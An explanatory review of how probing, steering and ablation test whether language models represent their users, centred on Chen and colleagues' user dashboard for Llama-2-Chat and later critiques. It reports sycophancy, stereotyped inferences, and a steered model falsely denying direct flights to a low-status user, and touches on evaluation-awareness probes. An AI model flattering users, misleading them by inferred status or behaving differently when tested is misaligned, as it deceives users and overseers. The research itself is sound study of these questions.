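# What steering and ablation can show about a language model's representation of its user: necessity, sufficiency and off-target effects

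## What a user representation is and how experiments test it

A user representation is activity inside a language model that carries information about the person the model is answering, such as their age, their expertise or an opinion they have stated. Papers often use "user model" to mean all the inferences a model makes about its user, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) does. A rater representation is activity that carries information about who or what will evaluate the answer. Researchers study both because chatbots adjust their answers to the user, sometimes for the worse. A chatbot may endorse a political view because the user seems to hold it, which researchers call sycophancy, or give poorer answers to people who seem less educated. The hypothesis is that a model's representation of its user or rater causes such answers.

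Researchers test a model's representation of its user by reading the model's internal activations, then changing them to see how this affects its answers. They can push the activations in a chosen direction, delete part of them, or copy them from one conversation into another.

### Reading and changing activations

A language model with the usual transformer design processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its result to. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open-weight chat model Meta released in 2023, this vector has 5,120 numbers. Its values on a particular input are called activations, and h below stands for one vector of activations.

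A direction is a unit vector v in this space that researchers take to stand for a concept. The dot product h·v measures how far h extends along v. A common way to find a direction is to average the activations from each of two sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a "refusal direction" this way, using prompts that a model should decline and harmless prompts. Researchers can also use a probe's weights as the direction.

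A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations. The simplest kind computes p = σ(h·θ), where h is the list of activations, θ is a list of fitted weights, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. Probing doesn't change the model, so an accurate probe shows that a classifier can extract the information from the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

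Steering replaces h with h + αv while the model runs, with a strength α that the experimenter picks. Directional ablation replaces h with h − (h·v)v, which removes the component of h along v, since (h − (h·v)v)·v = h·v − h·v = 0. In two dimensions, with h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), steering at α = 2 gives (5, 4) and ablation gives (0, 4). Steering at a given α moves every h by the same amount, whereas ablation moves each h by the size of its component along v.

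Less selective forms of ablation replace a component's whole output with zero, its average over a dataset, or its value on another input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes all three and reports the objection that zeros and averages take the model too far from any activations it could really have.

In activation patching, the experimenter saves an activation from a run on one prompt, writes it over the activation at the same place in a run on a second prompt, and sees how the second run's output changes. Suppose two prompts are identical except that the user claims to be a retired physicist in one and a twelve-year-old in the other. If copying one vector from the physicist's run into the child's run makes the answer more technical, that vector contains something that can affect how technical the answer is.

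### Sufficiency, necessity and normal use

A representation is *sufficient* for a change in the output if altering the representation causes that change in the tested context. It is *necessary* for an output if that output would not have occurred without it. It is in *normal use* if, on ordinary inputs and without intervention, it varies and later layers use it to produce the behaviour.

The textbook *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses a stricter definition, counting a component as sufficient only if the behaviour occurs when that component alone is active. Steering cannot show this, because the rest of the network keeps running. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes more cautious claims, which are closer to what the experiments can show. It says that ablation suggests necessity on a distribution of inputs, that steering suggests sufficiency in a context, and that both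 can create activations unlike those of any natural input.

None of the three properties follows from either of the others. Two toy circuits from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) show the difference between sufficiency and necessity. Suppose a chatbot simplifies its answer if signal A is on (the user seems young) *or* signal B is on (the question uses short words). Switching A on when both are off makes the answer simpler, so A is sufficient there. Switching A off when both are on leaves the answer simple because B is still on, so A is not necessary. Now suppose the chatbot simplifies only if A *and* B are on. Switching A off when both are on brings back the full answer, so A is necessary. Switching A on when both are off changes nothing, so A is not sufficient. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) points out that in the "and" case, a search that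 restores one component at a time and discards whatever has no effect will find only part of the circuit or miss it altogether.

Steering can succeed through a route that ordinary inputs never activate. Signal A might hold the same value in every real conversation, yet later layers might still respond when an experimenter raises it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) makes the same point about patching, which can reproduce an output through dormant components, whereas a claim about mechanism concerns the computation of the unmodified model. Showing that A is necessary doesn't establish that it represents the user either, because A could be a constant that later layers need to work properly. Removing it would then eliminate the simplified answers even though A never carried information about any user.

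Conversely, A can cause the simplified answers in ordinary conversations without being sufficient or necessary for them. In the "and" circuit, A can vary from user to user and drive these answers, but switching it on has no effect where B is off. If the network contains a backup that takes over whenever A is missing, A is not necessary even if it produces the answers in every ordinary conversation.

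*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the causal claims of interpretability research using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The lowest rung concerns associations, or whether A and B go together. Probes supply this kind of evidence. The second rung concerns interventions, or whether changing A changes B. Steering, ablation and patching belong here, and their results are typically averages over a set of prompts. The top rung concerns counterfactuals, or whether changing A would have changed B in a single case that has already occurred, such as the model's response to a particular input. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next rung up.

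This account places necessity at the top. A set of components S is necessary for the output y on a given input x₀ if removing S changes that output, that is, if y(x₀ with S removed) ≠ y(x₀). An average over prompts cannot establish necessity for any one prompt. An ablation that lowers the overall rate of flattering answers may have removed flattery from many conversations and introduced it into a few, and the rate does not show which answers depended on the representation.

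Joshi and colleagues illustrate the top rung with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask what the output would have been if layer 5 had held the activation it has for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps. The first is to infer, from everything observed about this run, which other factors produced the output. The second is to set the activation to its Colosseum value, and the third is to run the computation forward with those other factors held fixed. Standard patching carries out only the second step.

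A transformer with fixed weights that always picks the most likely next token gives the same answer every time. An experimenter can therefore rerun the same prompt with one vector changed, whereas a doctor can't repeat a patient's illness with a different treatment. This removes a large part of the difficulty of testing counterfactuals. But the experimenter still has to decide what "without S" means (zero, an average, or another user's value) and whether later layers may react to the change or must stay as they were. The same representation can look necessary on a prompt under one choice and dispensable under another. Joshi and colleagues list as an open problem the question of when patching in a transformer coincides with a true counterfactual.

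Their paper also includes a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. In roughly half of the claims, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. The annotators judged strength largely from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure measures how claims are worded, not how many findings are false. Steering results can be overstated in the same way. If adding a vector reliably shifts answers, the experimenter has found what Joshi and colleagues call a control handle, but needs further evidence to conclude that the model represents the concept and uses it to compute its answers.

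### Chen and colleagues' dashboard

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied probes and steering to user representations in Llama-2-Chat-13B. They wanted to build a prototype panel beside the chat window that would show the model's apparent estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and let the user change it. They did not expect to find a perfectly reliable internal model of the user.

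Real conversations with labelled users were scarce, so the researchers used GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to generate 13,900 synthetic ones, each meant to reflect a given user attribute, such as being male or upper-class. As a check, they had GPT-4 classify the attribute from the text. Its answer matched the assigned label in 88% of the conversations for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. They reported no figure for education because GPT-4 could not determine a user's education unless the conversation mentioned it explicitly.

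They trained two sets of linear probes on the residual stream. For the *reading probes*, they appended "I think the age of this user is" (or gender, or another attribute) to the conversation and used the activation at the last token. For the *control probes*, they appended nothing and used the activation at the end of the user's last message, where the model starts its reply. Both sets did well on held-out synthetic conversations. However, Garg (2026) found in *How High Is 0.6?* that the wording of the conversations alone predicts the attributes almost as accurately. On comments by 3,044 Reddit users of known gender, the reading probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and the control probe 0.70.

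Chen and colleagues used a probe's weight vector as the steering direction, adding it to the activations in layers 20 to 29 with strength N = 8 (N is their symbol for α). They chose the layers and strength using a few questions outside the test set, and added the vector repeatedly at the last token until the reply was complete. Dose is a separate matter, and refers to how the added vector compares with the changes in activations that natural conversations produce.

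For each user attribute, the test used 30 questions whose answers might depend on that attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, steered toward contrasting settings of the attribute: older adult or adolescent, female or male, college education or some schooling, high or low status. GPT-4 saw both answers in random order and chose the one more targeted to a specified user, such as a female user. Guessing would be right half the time.

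| Attribute | Accuracy, reading probe | Accuracy, control probe | Steering success, reading probe | Steering success, control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

With the control probes, GPT-4 matched 117 of the 120 pairs correctly. The other probes predicted the attributes slightly better but steered the model less well on all four, even though the experimenters used the same steering strength for both sets, so in this study more accurate decoding did not bring better control.

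This is good evidence of sufficiency. Both answers in a pair came from a steered model, so the general disturbance that any steering might cause would not be enough for GPT-4 to identify the answer meant for the adolescent. In a separate check, the model recommended more expensive cars and New York apartments as it was steered more strongly towards high status.

The success rate doesn't measure how steered answers differ from unsteered ones, though, or whether they are accurate. GPT-4 compared the two steered answers only with each other, and tone could decide its choice: the high-status answer about cars opened with "Good day to you, sir/madam!" On the central dogma of molecular biology, the answer for a user with some schooling included the false claim that a new cell makes a copy of itself and that this copy is a protein, but the pair still counted as a success.

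Some evidence came from conversations without steering. In a study with 19 participants, the dashboard's estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns. Chen and colleagues also saw several cases in which the probe was wrong about the person but agreed with the model's behaviour. For example, the model kept suggesting dresses to one man while the dashboard classified him as female. This could happen if the model used the representation that the probe reads to choose its answers, or if something in the man's messages separately influenced the probe and the answers in the same direction.

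Later work tests newer models and adds controls. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions about the user of a conversation. They then trained a compressed vector of 128 numbers to reproduce those answers in a copy of the model that had never seen the conversation. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with this vector flipped 78% of the model's answers about the targeted attribute. Steering with the ordinary activations flipped 21%, and a random vector of the same size flipped 13%. In Qwen3-8B, the random vector alone flipped 27%, which shows why this control is useful. These figures measure the model's answers about its user, not the advice it gives that user. But the paper also reports that changing the user's inferred intent changes whether a model refuses the same harmful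 request. The case for sufficiency is therefore stronger than it was in 2024.

The most troubling result in the dashboard study involved a user living in Los Angeles who asked Llama-2-Chat for the best way to get to Hawaii. The model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After Chen and colleagues set its representation of the user to low socioeconomic status, it replied that no direct flights were available. Recommending the cheaper connection would have been personalisation, perhaps even welcome, but this answer was false and contradicted the model's own unsteered answer. The experiment shows that steering towards low status in ten layers throughout the reply can produce this falsehood. Chen and colleagues did not measure how often people who merely write like someone short of money get the same reply, so the study does not show whether the model misleads such users without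 steering.

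## What a probe shows and what its accuracy leaves open

Chen and colleagues' reading probe picked the right age group for 98% of the synthetic users in their test set. One explanation is that Llama-2-Chat infers its user's age and represents it in its activations. Another is that the probe detects wording that makes the user's age plain, such as mentions of homework and a curfew, which the activations have to encode anyway for the model to reply. Or the probe may have learned from its training examples which activations go with which label, even though the model never sorts its users by age. All three would produce high accuracy, so telling them apart takes further measurements.

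### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from what the probe itself learns. They studied ELMo, an early language model, using part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might count as a past-tense verb in every sentence. ELMo's activations cannot reflect these arbitrary tags, so a probe can score well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang drew the random tags with the same frequencies as the real ones, so that guessing a common tag would help about equally on both tasks.

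Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the control task's random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer raised accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points but greatly increased the probe's capacity to memorise. Cutting the layer to 10 units left accuracy at 97.2% and raised selectivity to 16.6. Ranking a model's layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks most informative. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

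Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, applied the method to newer models. In one task, the model has to name an object's usual colour. Nadaf trained a probe with a hidden layer on the activations of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, and counted a prediction as correct if the right colour was among the probe's ten best guesses. The probe scored 0.824. A second probe, trained on the same activations but with colours assigned to objects at random, scored 0.882. The selectivity, which is the first score minus the second, is −0.059 (calculated before rounding). Without the control, the first probe's score would have looked like good evidence that the activations contain each object's colour.

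The control probe scored well because the task has only about eight colours and the scoring allows ten guesses, so a probe can ignore the object, list the common colours and nearly always be right. Memorising cannot explain the score, because Nadaf tested both probes on objects that were absent from their training data. The negative selectivity is therefore poor evidence that the colour is missing from the activations, since the real probe had almost no room to do better than the control. Nadaf got the same null result on all six models.

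Nadaf could still steer this task. The steering vector was the average activation on prompts containing worked examples minus the average on prompts without them. Adding it led Llama to name the right colour in up to 48% of cases. Nadaf also compared steering with decoding across 12 tasks and six models, or 72 combinations, counting a method as successful if it passed 10% accuracy. The decoder was the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to activations from earlier layers. Only steering succeeded in 10 combinations, and only the logit lens succeeded in 3.

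The 10 cases are weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. The probe with a hidden layer, checked against its control, recovered the answer in five of them. Three of the other five come from the object-colour task, where the probe test was very unlikely to succeed. Steering and decoding may also involve different information. Nadaf argues that the vectors carry an instruction, such as "name the colour", rather than any particular colour. Such a vector could steer the model well without containing the answer that the decoder is meant to recover.

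### What the user's words give away

A control task does not show whether a probe is just picking up an attribute that is plain in the wording. Suppose an experimenter gave every synthetic user in Chen and colleagues' data a random age group. No probe could predict the random label of a user outside its training data, so control accuracy would be about 0.25, the same as guessing. The selectivity for age would then be about 0.98 − 0.25 = 0.73. A probe that picked up only words like "homework" could get the same high figure.

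A classifier trained on the text alone tests for this. In October 2026, Garg trained one on the conversations that Chen and colleagues had released. It used the frequencies of single words, word pairs and short runs of characters, without a language model. It predicted the four attributes from the user's messages alone, with accuracies between 0.91 and 0.98.

Garg calls what simple features of the input already predict the *floor*. The *ceiling* is the best score that anything could achieve from the full input, and the *headroom* is the gap between the two. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

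U_H = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A value of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple features, a negative value means it does worse, and 1 means it reaches the ceiling. Garg had no way to measure the ceiling for user attributes and set it to 1. For gender, the floor from the whole conversation is 0.92 and the reading probe's accuracy is 0.94, so U_H = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25, or 0.27 with unrounded values.

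| Attribute | Floor, whole conversation | Floor, user's words only | Floor, trained on GPT-3.5 conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat ones | U_H, reading probe | U_H, control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.11 | −0.78 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.27 | −0.09 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.98 | no data | −0.24 | −1.17 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.14 | −0.43 |

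All four reading probes lie within the 95% confidence interval of the floor, and all four control probes lie below the floor. The U_H values look large because the floor leaves little room for improvement. For education, a U_H of −0.24 reflects an accuracy of 0.96 against a floor of 0.97, so Garg relies on the raw accuracies here. Accuracy dropped when the training and test conversations came from different models, which suggests that part of what the classifier learned was GPT-3.5's writing style, which is unrelated to the user.

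Garg does not conclude that Llama-2-Chat lacks a user representation. The probe accuracies can't settle whether it has one. The synthetic conversations are designed to reveal the attribute, so probes would score the same whether or not the model inferred its user's age. The word-based classifier's high accuracy doesn't invalidate the steering results either, since the control probes steered the model well despite being less accurate than that classifier.

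Some published probes far outperform text classifiers. Garg also examined probes that Marks and Tegmark trained in 2023 to tell true statements from false ones. After training on number comparisons, the probes classified Spanish–English translations as true or false with an accuracy of 0.97. A text classifier trained and tested in the same way scored 0.49, no better than guessing, because the wording of number comparisons doesn't help classify translations. Researchers could test a probe for a user's age or education in a similar way.

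Low probe accuracy is just as hard to interpret. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained probes on Gemma and Llama models using conversations with real participants, who had reported their own demographics. These probes did much worse than those for role-played users. Their best macro F1 score, an accuracy measure out of 100 that gives each group equal weight, was around 40 with all groups included and around 70 with two balanced groups. But when the researchers asked Kimi, another language model, to infer the demographics from the conversations, it did better than always guessing the most common group only for gender and English proficiency. The participants may have revealed little about themselves in the conversations.

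Garg shows how such a shortage of information can look like a poor representation. In a small transformer trained to combine the results of simulated studies, a change in the data cut a probe's R², the share of the variation it predicts, from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe's share of the headroom hardly changed (0.78 before, 0.82 after). The new data contained less information about the quantity, and the model still recovered most of that information.

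Probes for rater representations have a similar problem, because test questions tend to look different from ordinary requests. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) rewrote prompts to separate the format of a benchmark from the context of an evaluation, and concluded that linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct may be tracking format. A probe's direction also depends on the experimenter's phrasing. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that two "being evaluated" directions built from different phrasings of the idea are far less aligned than two built from the same phrasing on separate halves of the data. Neither paper claims that models have no representation of being tested.

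### Probes with a "no information" class

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, objected that attributes in Chen and colleagues' data mostly appear as stereotypes held by the model that wrote the conversations, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of stereotypes. To control what the wording reveals, they built 14,000 conversations from templates. The simulated user opens either by stating an attribute ("Hello I am a 16-year-old") or with a greeting that reveals nothing, then makes six requests for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some conversations use neutral items such as bread, and others use items that people associate with a group, such as miso soup for Asian users.

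The researchers trained linear probes for age, gender, race and socioeconomic status on the opening messages only. They gave each probe an extra class, "no information", for openings that reveal nothing. Without this class, a probe that picks the most likely group would assign one to every user, even when the model has inferred nothing about them. The researchers appended "I think the race of this user is" (or another attribute) before taking the activations, as Chen and colleagues had done for their reading probes.

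In all three models tested (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B), the probes reached 100% accuracy on the openings within the first half of the layers. This task is easy, because the openings either state the attribute outright or don't mention it. The later turns are more informative. Among users who had not stated their race, Gemma's probe classed 7.4% as Asian when they discussed neutral items and 98.8% when they discussed stereotypically Asian items. For Llama, the share rose from zero to 24.6%. Stating an identity helped, but Llama's probe still assigned the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time when the topics clashed with the user's stated gender.

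When users who had not disclosed an attribute asked the models directly what it was, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. Stereotypes appeared more often in responses to indirect requests. For example, after a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, a user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", and it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

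Because the probes learned only from the openings, they cannot have memorised that miso soup goes with the label "Asian". The association must come from the model's activations. But the activations might represent the *topic* as Asian rather than the user, and a probe trained on users who say they are Asian could respond to either. The appended sentence also complicates the result, because it prompts the model to guess the user's race, which the model might never do when only recommending a soup.

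In neutral conversations, the probes kept predicting "no information" for OLMo and largely for Llama, but the age probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child", and Gemma's predictions for the other attributes became more random as the conversation went on. Neplenbroek and colleagues had trained the "no information" class on short greetings, which may not be adequate training for classifying six rounds of talk about food and hobbies. Some of the later predictions are therefore probably probe errors and not inferences by the model. The effect of stereotypes is believable because of the comparison with equally long neutral conversations.

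Steering with the probe weights gave mixed results. When the topics clashed with the identity a user had stated, steering towards the stated group made it the model's most probable completion in more than 77% of conversations. When the user had stated no identity, steering towards "no information" generally failed to stop the model from making assumptions, even though the probe had separated the greetings from the introductions perfectly. With this steering, answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

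### Readable information and used information

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested which parts of the activations read by a probe affect the model's answers. Their probe separates true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct almost perfectly. The researchers told the model to answer deceptively, and it replied to each statement with "True" or "False". They broke the activations into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of learned directions, called features. This one has 16,384 features, with only a few active at a time.

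They ranked the features in two ways. One ranking used |w·d|, which measures how closely a feature's direction d lines up with the probe's weights w. The other used gradients to estimate how much a small change in the feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. They then removed sets of features and counted how many answers flipped.

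Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Yet removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading much more than removing the shared ones did (a relative shift of 0.24 against 0.05). A probe's reading can therefore change substantially while most of the model's answers stay the same.

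The gap narrowed in a stricter test, in which Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and removed them on the other half. The shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The researchers had picked the shared features partly for their estimated influence on the answer, but this can't fully explain their larger effect, because the features with the greatest estimated influence, chosen without regard to the probe, flipped only 5.4%.

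Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of the model's answers, but the probe's weights were a poor guide to which parts of the direction had this effect. The experiment also gives no reason to think that the researchers had found a direction that turns deception on or off. In one run of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The evidence comes from one layer of one model on a task about facts, so it is a reason for caution in studies of users, but it doesn't measure how their probes behave.

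In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a model played both partners in conversations about planning research. The partners had four levels of expertise, which showed only in how they wrote. Probes could read this expertise from the early layers, but it affected the model's output only past the middle of the network. An attribute that the partner stated outright did not show this gap between where probes could read it and where it affected the output. An experimenter who steers at the earliest layer where a probe is accurate could therefore see no effect and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the attribute.

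Probe accuracy is also a poor way to choose between two versions of a user representation. Holmov and colleagues found that probes on their compressed vector and on the ordinary activations had macro F1 scores within four points of each other in all three models, but the compressed vector was much better for steering.

### What a probe study of users needs

Garg concludes that testing for a user representation would require conversations whose wording does not cue the attribute. The text must still contain some trace of the attribute, because a model that sees only the text has no other source of information about the user. Without that trace, the attribute could not appear in the activations. The conversations therefore need to let a reader infer the attribute without letting a classifier that only counts words detect it.

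If a user says she started school in the year the Berlin Wall fell, anyone who knows the date can estimate her age. A text classifier trained on conversations that mention other events will have learned nothing that helps here, but a probe could still succeed if the model had inferred her age. The text classifier needs the same training and test conversations as the probe, and the results should report the two accuracies together. A probe with a hidden layer also needs a control task, with scoring strict enough that listing every possible label doesn't count as success. If the probe has a "no information" class, its training examples should include conversations as long as those in the test.

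A causal test has to change the representation that the probe reads and measure the effect on the model's ordinary answers. For the user who mentioned the Berlin Wall, an experimenter could shift the age representation and check whether the pension advice changes. Asking the model "how old am I?" would not be enough, because it may answer that question by a different route from the one it uses to give advice. The experimenter should repeat the test at several layers, because the layer where a probe first succeeds may be too early to affect anything. Removing the representation is also informative, as long as a newly fitted probe can no longer recover the information. Chen and colleagues ran a causal test and Garg ran a text baseline, but neither did both. Doing both on the same conversations would show whether the information that a probe finds beyond the wording also changes the advice.

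## Why successful steering does not show normal use

Suppose an experimenter adds an "expert user" vector to a chatbot's activations and the answers become more technical. This shows that adding the vector can change the answers, but not that the chatbot's activations move along that vector when a real expert writes to it, or that such movement makes its answers to experts technical.

### The gradient argument

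Let s(h) be a score computed from the model's output, such as how strongly it prefers a technical answer to a simple one, given the activation vector h at one layer. The gradient g lists the slopes of s, so its first entry is the rate at which the score changes as the first number in h increases, and so on. For a small push along v,

s(h + αv) ≈ s(h) + α(g·v).

The score therefore changes by about α(g·v). This change depends on the strength α and on how far v points in the same direction as g, but not on how activations differ between users. Any vector with a component along g will move the score, even if h·v is the same for every user.

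If an activation consists of two numbers and g = (1, 1), steering along (0, 1) moves the score exactly as much as steering along (1, 0). But if the first number varies between users and the second is always 3, only the first contributes to differences in how the model treats them.

The same formula shows why random vectors can change answers. In d dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of about 1/√d along g, which is about 1/72 for Llama-2-Chat-13B, with its 5,120 dimensions. To first order, a random vector at strength 72 therefore typically moves the score as far, up or down, as the best possible vector does at strength 1. This is why experimenters compare their vector with unrelated ones of the same size.

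### What normal use requires

A model normally uses v only if h·v varies between users and later layers respond to that variation. To explain a particular behaviour, the variation must also be large enough to produce it. Steering shows that later layers respond when h is shifted along v, although a large shift may work through a dormant pathway. It gives no evidence that h·v varies between users, or that it varies enough to explain the behaviour.

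The size requirement can be put in the same terms as the gradient argument. Let Δh be the average activation for experts minus the average for novices. It has a part along v and a remainder r, so the gap in the score between the two groups is approximately

g·Δh = (g·v)(Δh·v) + g·r.

The first term is the contribution of v, which is the slope found by steering multiplied by the natural difference between the groups. The second term covers everything else that differs between the two sets of conversations.

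In an example with invented numbers, steering by 8 units along v raises the score by 4.0, or 0.5 per unit. Experts and novices differ by 0.5 units along v in ordinary conversations, which accounts for 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the score. The observed gap between answers to experts and answers to novices is 2.0, so v accounts for only 0.25 / 2.0 = 12.5% of it, even though the steering effect was twice the size of the gap. The two groups would have to differ by 4 units along v for it to explain the whole gap.

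### Where the linear assumption fails

The figure of 12.5% assumes that the score rises at a constant rate, but other curves could give the same result at 8 units. If the score rises by 1.0 over the first 0.5 units and then levels off towards 4.0, the natural difference accounts for half of the gap. If the score doesn't change until the push reaches 5 units, the natural difference accounts for none of it.

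The measured effect of steering is often far from linear in its strength. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tried coefficients from 1 to 20 and found that most traits were expressed most strongly at low to moderate values and less strongly beyond them. The coherence and relevance of the answers fell across the whole range. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) fitted response curves and also ruled out an effect proportional to the strength.

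One reason is that the first-order formula leaves out a term that grows with α². This term is 256 times as large at 8 units as at 0.5 units, so it can dominate the steering result even if it is negligible in ordinary conversations. Transformers also rescale the activation vector before each layer's computation, so adding a very long vector shrinks the rest of the layer's input. Finally, g changes from prompt to prompt, so a slope measured on questions about cars may not hold for questions about pensions.

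### Matching the dose to natural variation

In the invented example the dose is 8 / 0.5, or 16 times the natural difference between the groups. Few steering studies choose their strength by comparing it with such a difference. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes current practice as ad hoc tuning. *IDEEA* (2026) describes a method that multiplies the steering vector by the standard deviation of the activations at each attention head, which at least ties the strength to natural variation. But that standard deviation covers every way in which the examples differ, and a claim about experts and novices should use the difference between those two groups. Chen and colleagues used a strength of 8 when their model denied that direct flights to Hawaii existed, and that strength also needs to be compared with the natural difference between groups.

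A dose-matched test replaces a novice's activation h with h + (m − h·v)v, where m is the average of h·v for experts. This moves the activation along v to the expert average and no further. If v accounts for the whole difference between the answers novices and experts get, the novice should now get an answer as technical as an expert's.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, ran a test of this kind on tasks unrelated to users. A Qwen model had to put present-tense verbs into the past tense, and a Llama model had to translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt gave ten examples, either with the correct answers or with the same answers shuffled. The researchers built a steering vector from the outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with correct answers, then added it at the last token of shuffled prompts to restore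 the right answer.

The vector produced 54% of the reference effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama. The reference effect is that of copying in the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and every later one. But in Qwen the vector was 77 times as long as the median natural difference between the two kinds of prompt, and in Llama it was 26 times as long. At the natural size, it had very little effect.

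This doesn't prove that the models don't use the direction normally. Copying the correct prompt's activation into that one layer also had less than 2% of the reference effect, although that activation is natural by definition. Later layers can still attend to the shuffled examples, so they may overwrite a change made at one token in one layer. A user's messages also stay in the context, so a dose-matched test of a user representation should cover all the layers and token positions where the two kinds of conversation differ. Otherwise, it may underestimate the representation's role.

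Shih and colleagues also gave an example of stronger evidence. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write the current state after each one. They then edited the model's internal record of a state without changing the written text. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's prediction changed to match. A conventional steering vector produced the desired next state in 64% of held-out cases in the first version, but at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the subspace that held the state. The two interventions had fairly similar success rates but made quite different changes inside the model.

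A comparable test for users would set the model's representation of the user's age to twelve and then ask different questions. If the model uses the edited age, it should mention a parent's permission when asked about opening a bank account and the legal driving age when asked about cars. Simpler vocabulary in every answer would be weaker evidence, because a steering vector for plain style would also produce it.

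*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, with probability one, no prompt produces exactly the activations of a steered model. Possible prompts are countable, so the activations they produce leave gaps everywhere in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one of these points almost never lands on another. This does not make dose matching pointless, because the theorem concerns only exact matches. It would hold equally for a push a billion times smaller than the natural difference between users, so it does not distinguish a realistic dose from an excessive one.

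Natural variation does help predict whether steering works. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found steering more reliable on datasets where examples with and without the target behaviour separate clearly along the steering direction. Successful steering is therefore some evidence of natural variation, but measuring h·v directly in real conversations gives better evidence and takes less work than the steering experiment.

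### Many vectors with the same effect

Steering also doesn't identify a unique vector. Two vectors with the same component along g have the same first-order effect on the score, so an experimenter can't tell them apart by that effect. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) calls two vectors equivalent if they produce the same outputs for every prompt at every steering strength, and argues formally that every steering vector has infinitely many equivalents that point in other directions.

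The first assumption is that the functions that produce the activations and turn them into outputs are differentiable almost everywhere. The second is that the prompts vary enough for different values of the trait, such as formal and informal, to produce distinguishable activations. The third is that at least some changes to the activations affect the output.

The proof replaces g with the Jacobian J, a table with one gradient for each token (word or word piece) in the model's vocabulary. Steering changes the next-token scores by about αJv. If some non-zero vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + βv₀) = Jv for any number β, so each β gives a different vector with the same first-order effect.

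The argument needs a nonzero v₀, which may not exist. In a typical model J has around 50,000 rows and 4,000 columns, and the three assumptions allow those columns to be linearly independent, in which case only v₀ = 0 would satisfy the equation. The same v₀ would also have to work for every prompt, although J changes with the prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that J's effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that noticeably affect the output, is far below 4,000. They measured ranks of 57 to 63 for a Llama model and 116 to 139 for a Qwen model, but these describe how activations vary over 200 prompts, not which directions have little effect on the output. They acknowledge that they have not shown the two to coincide.

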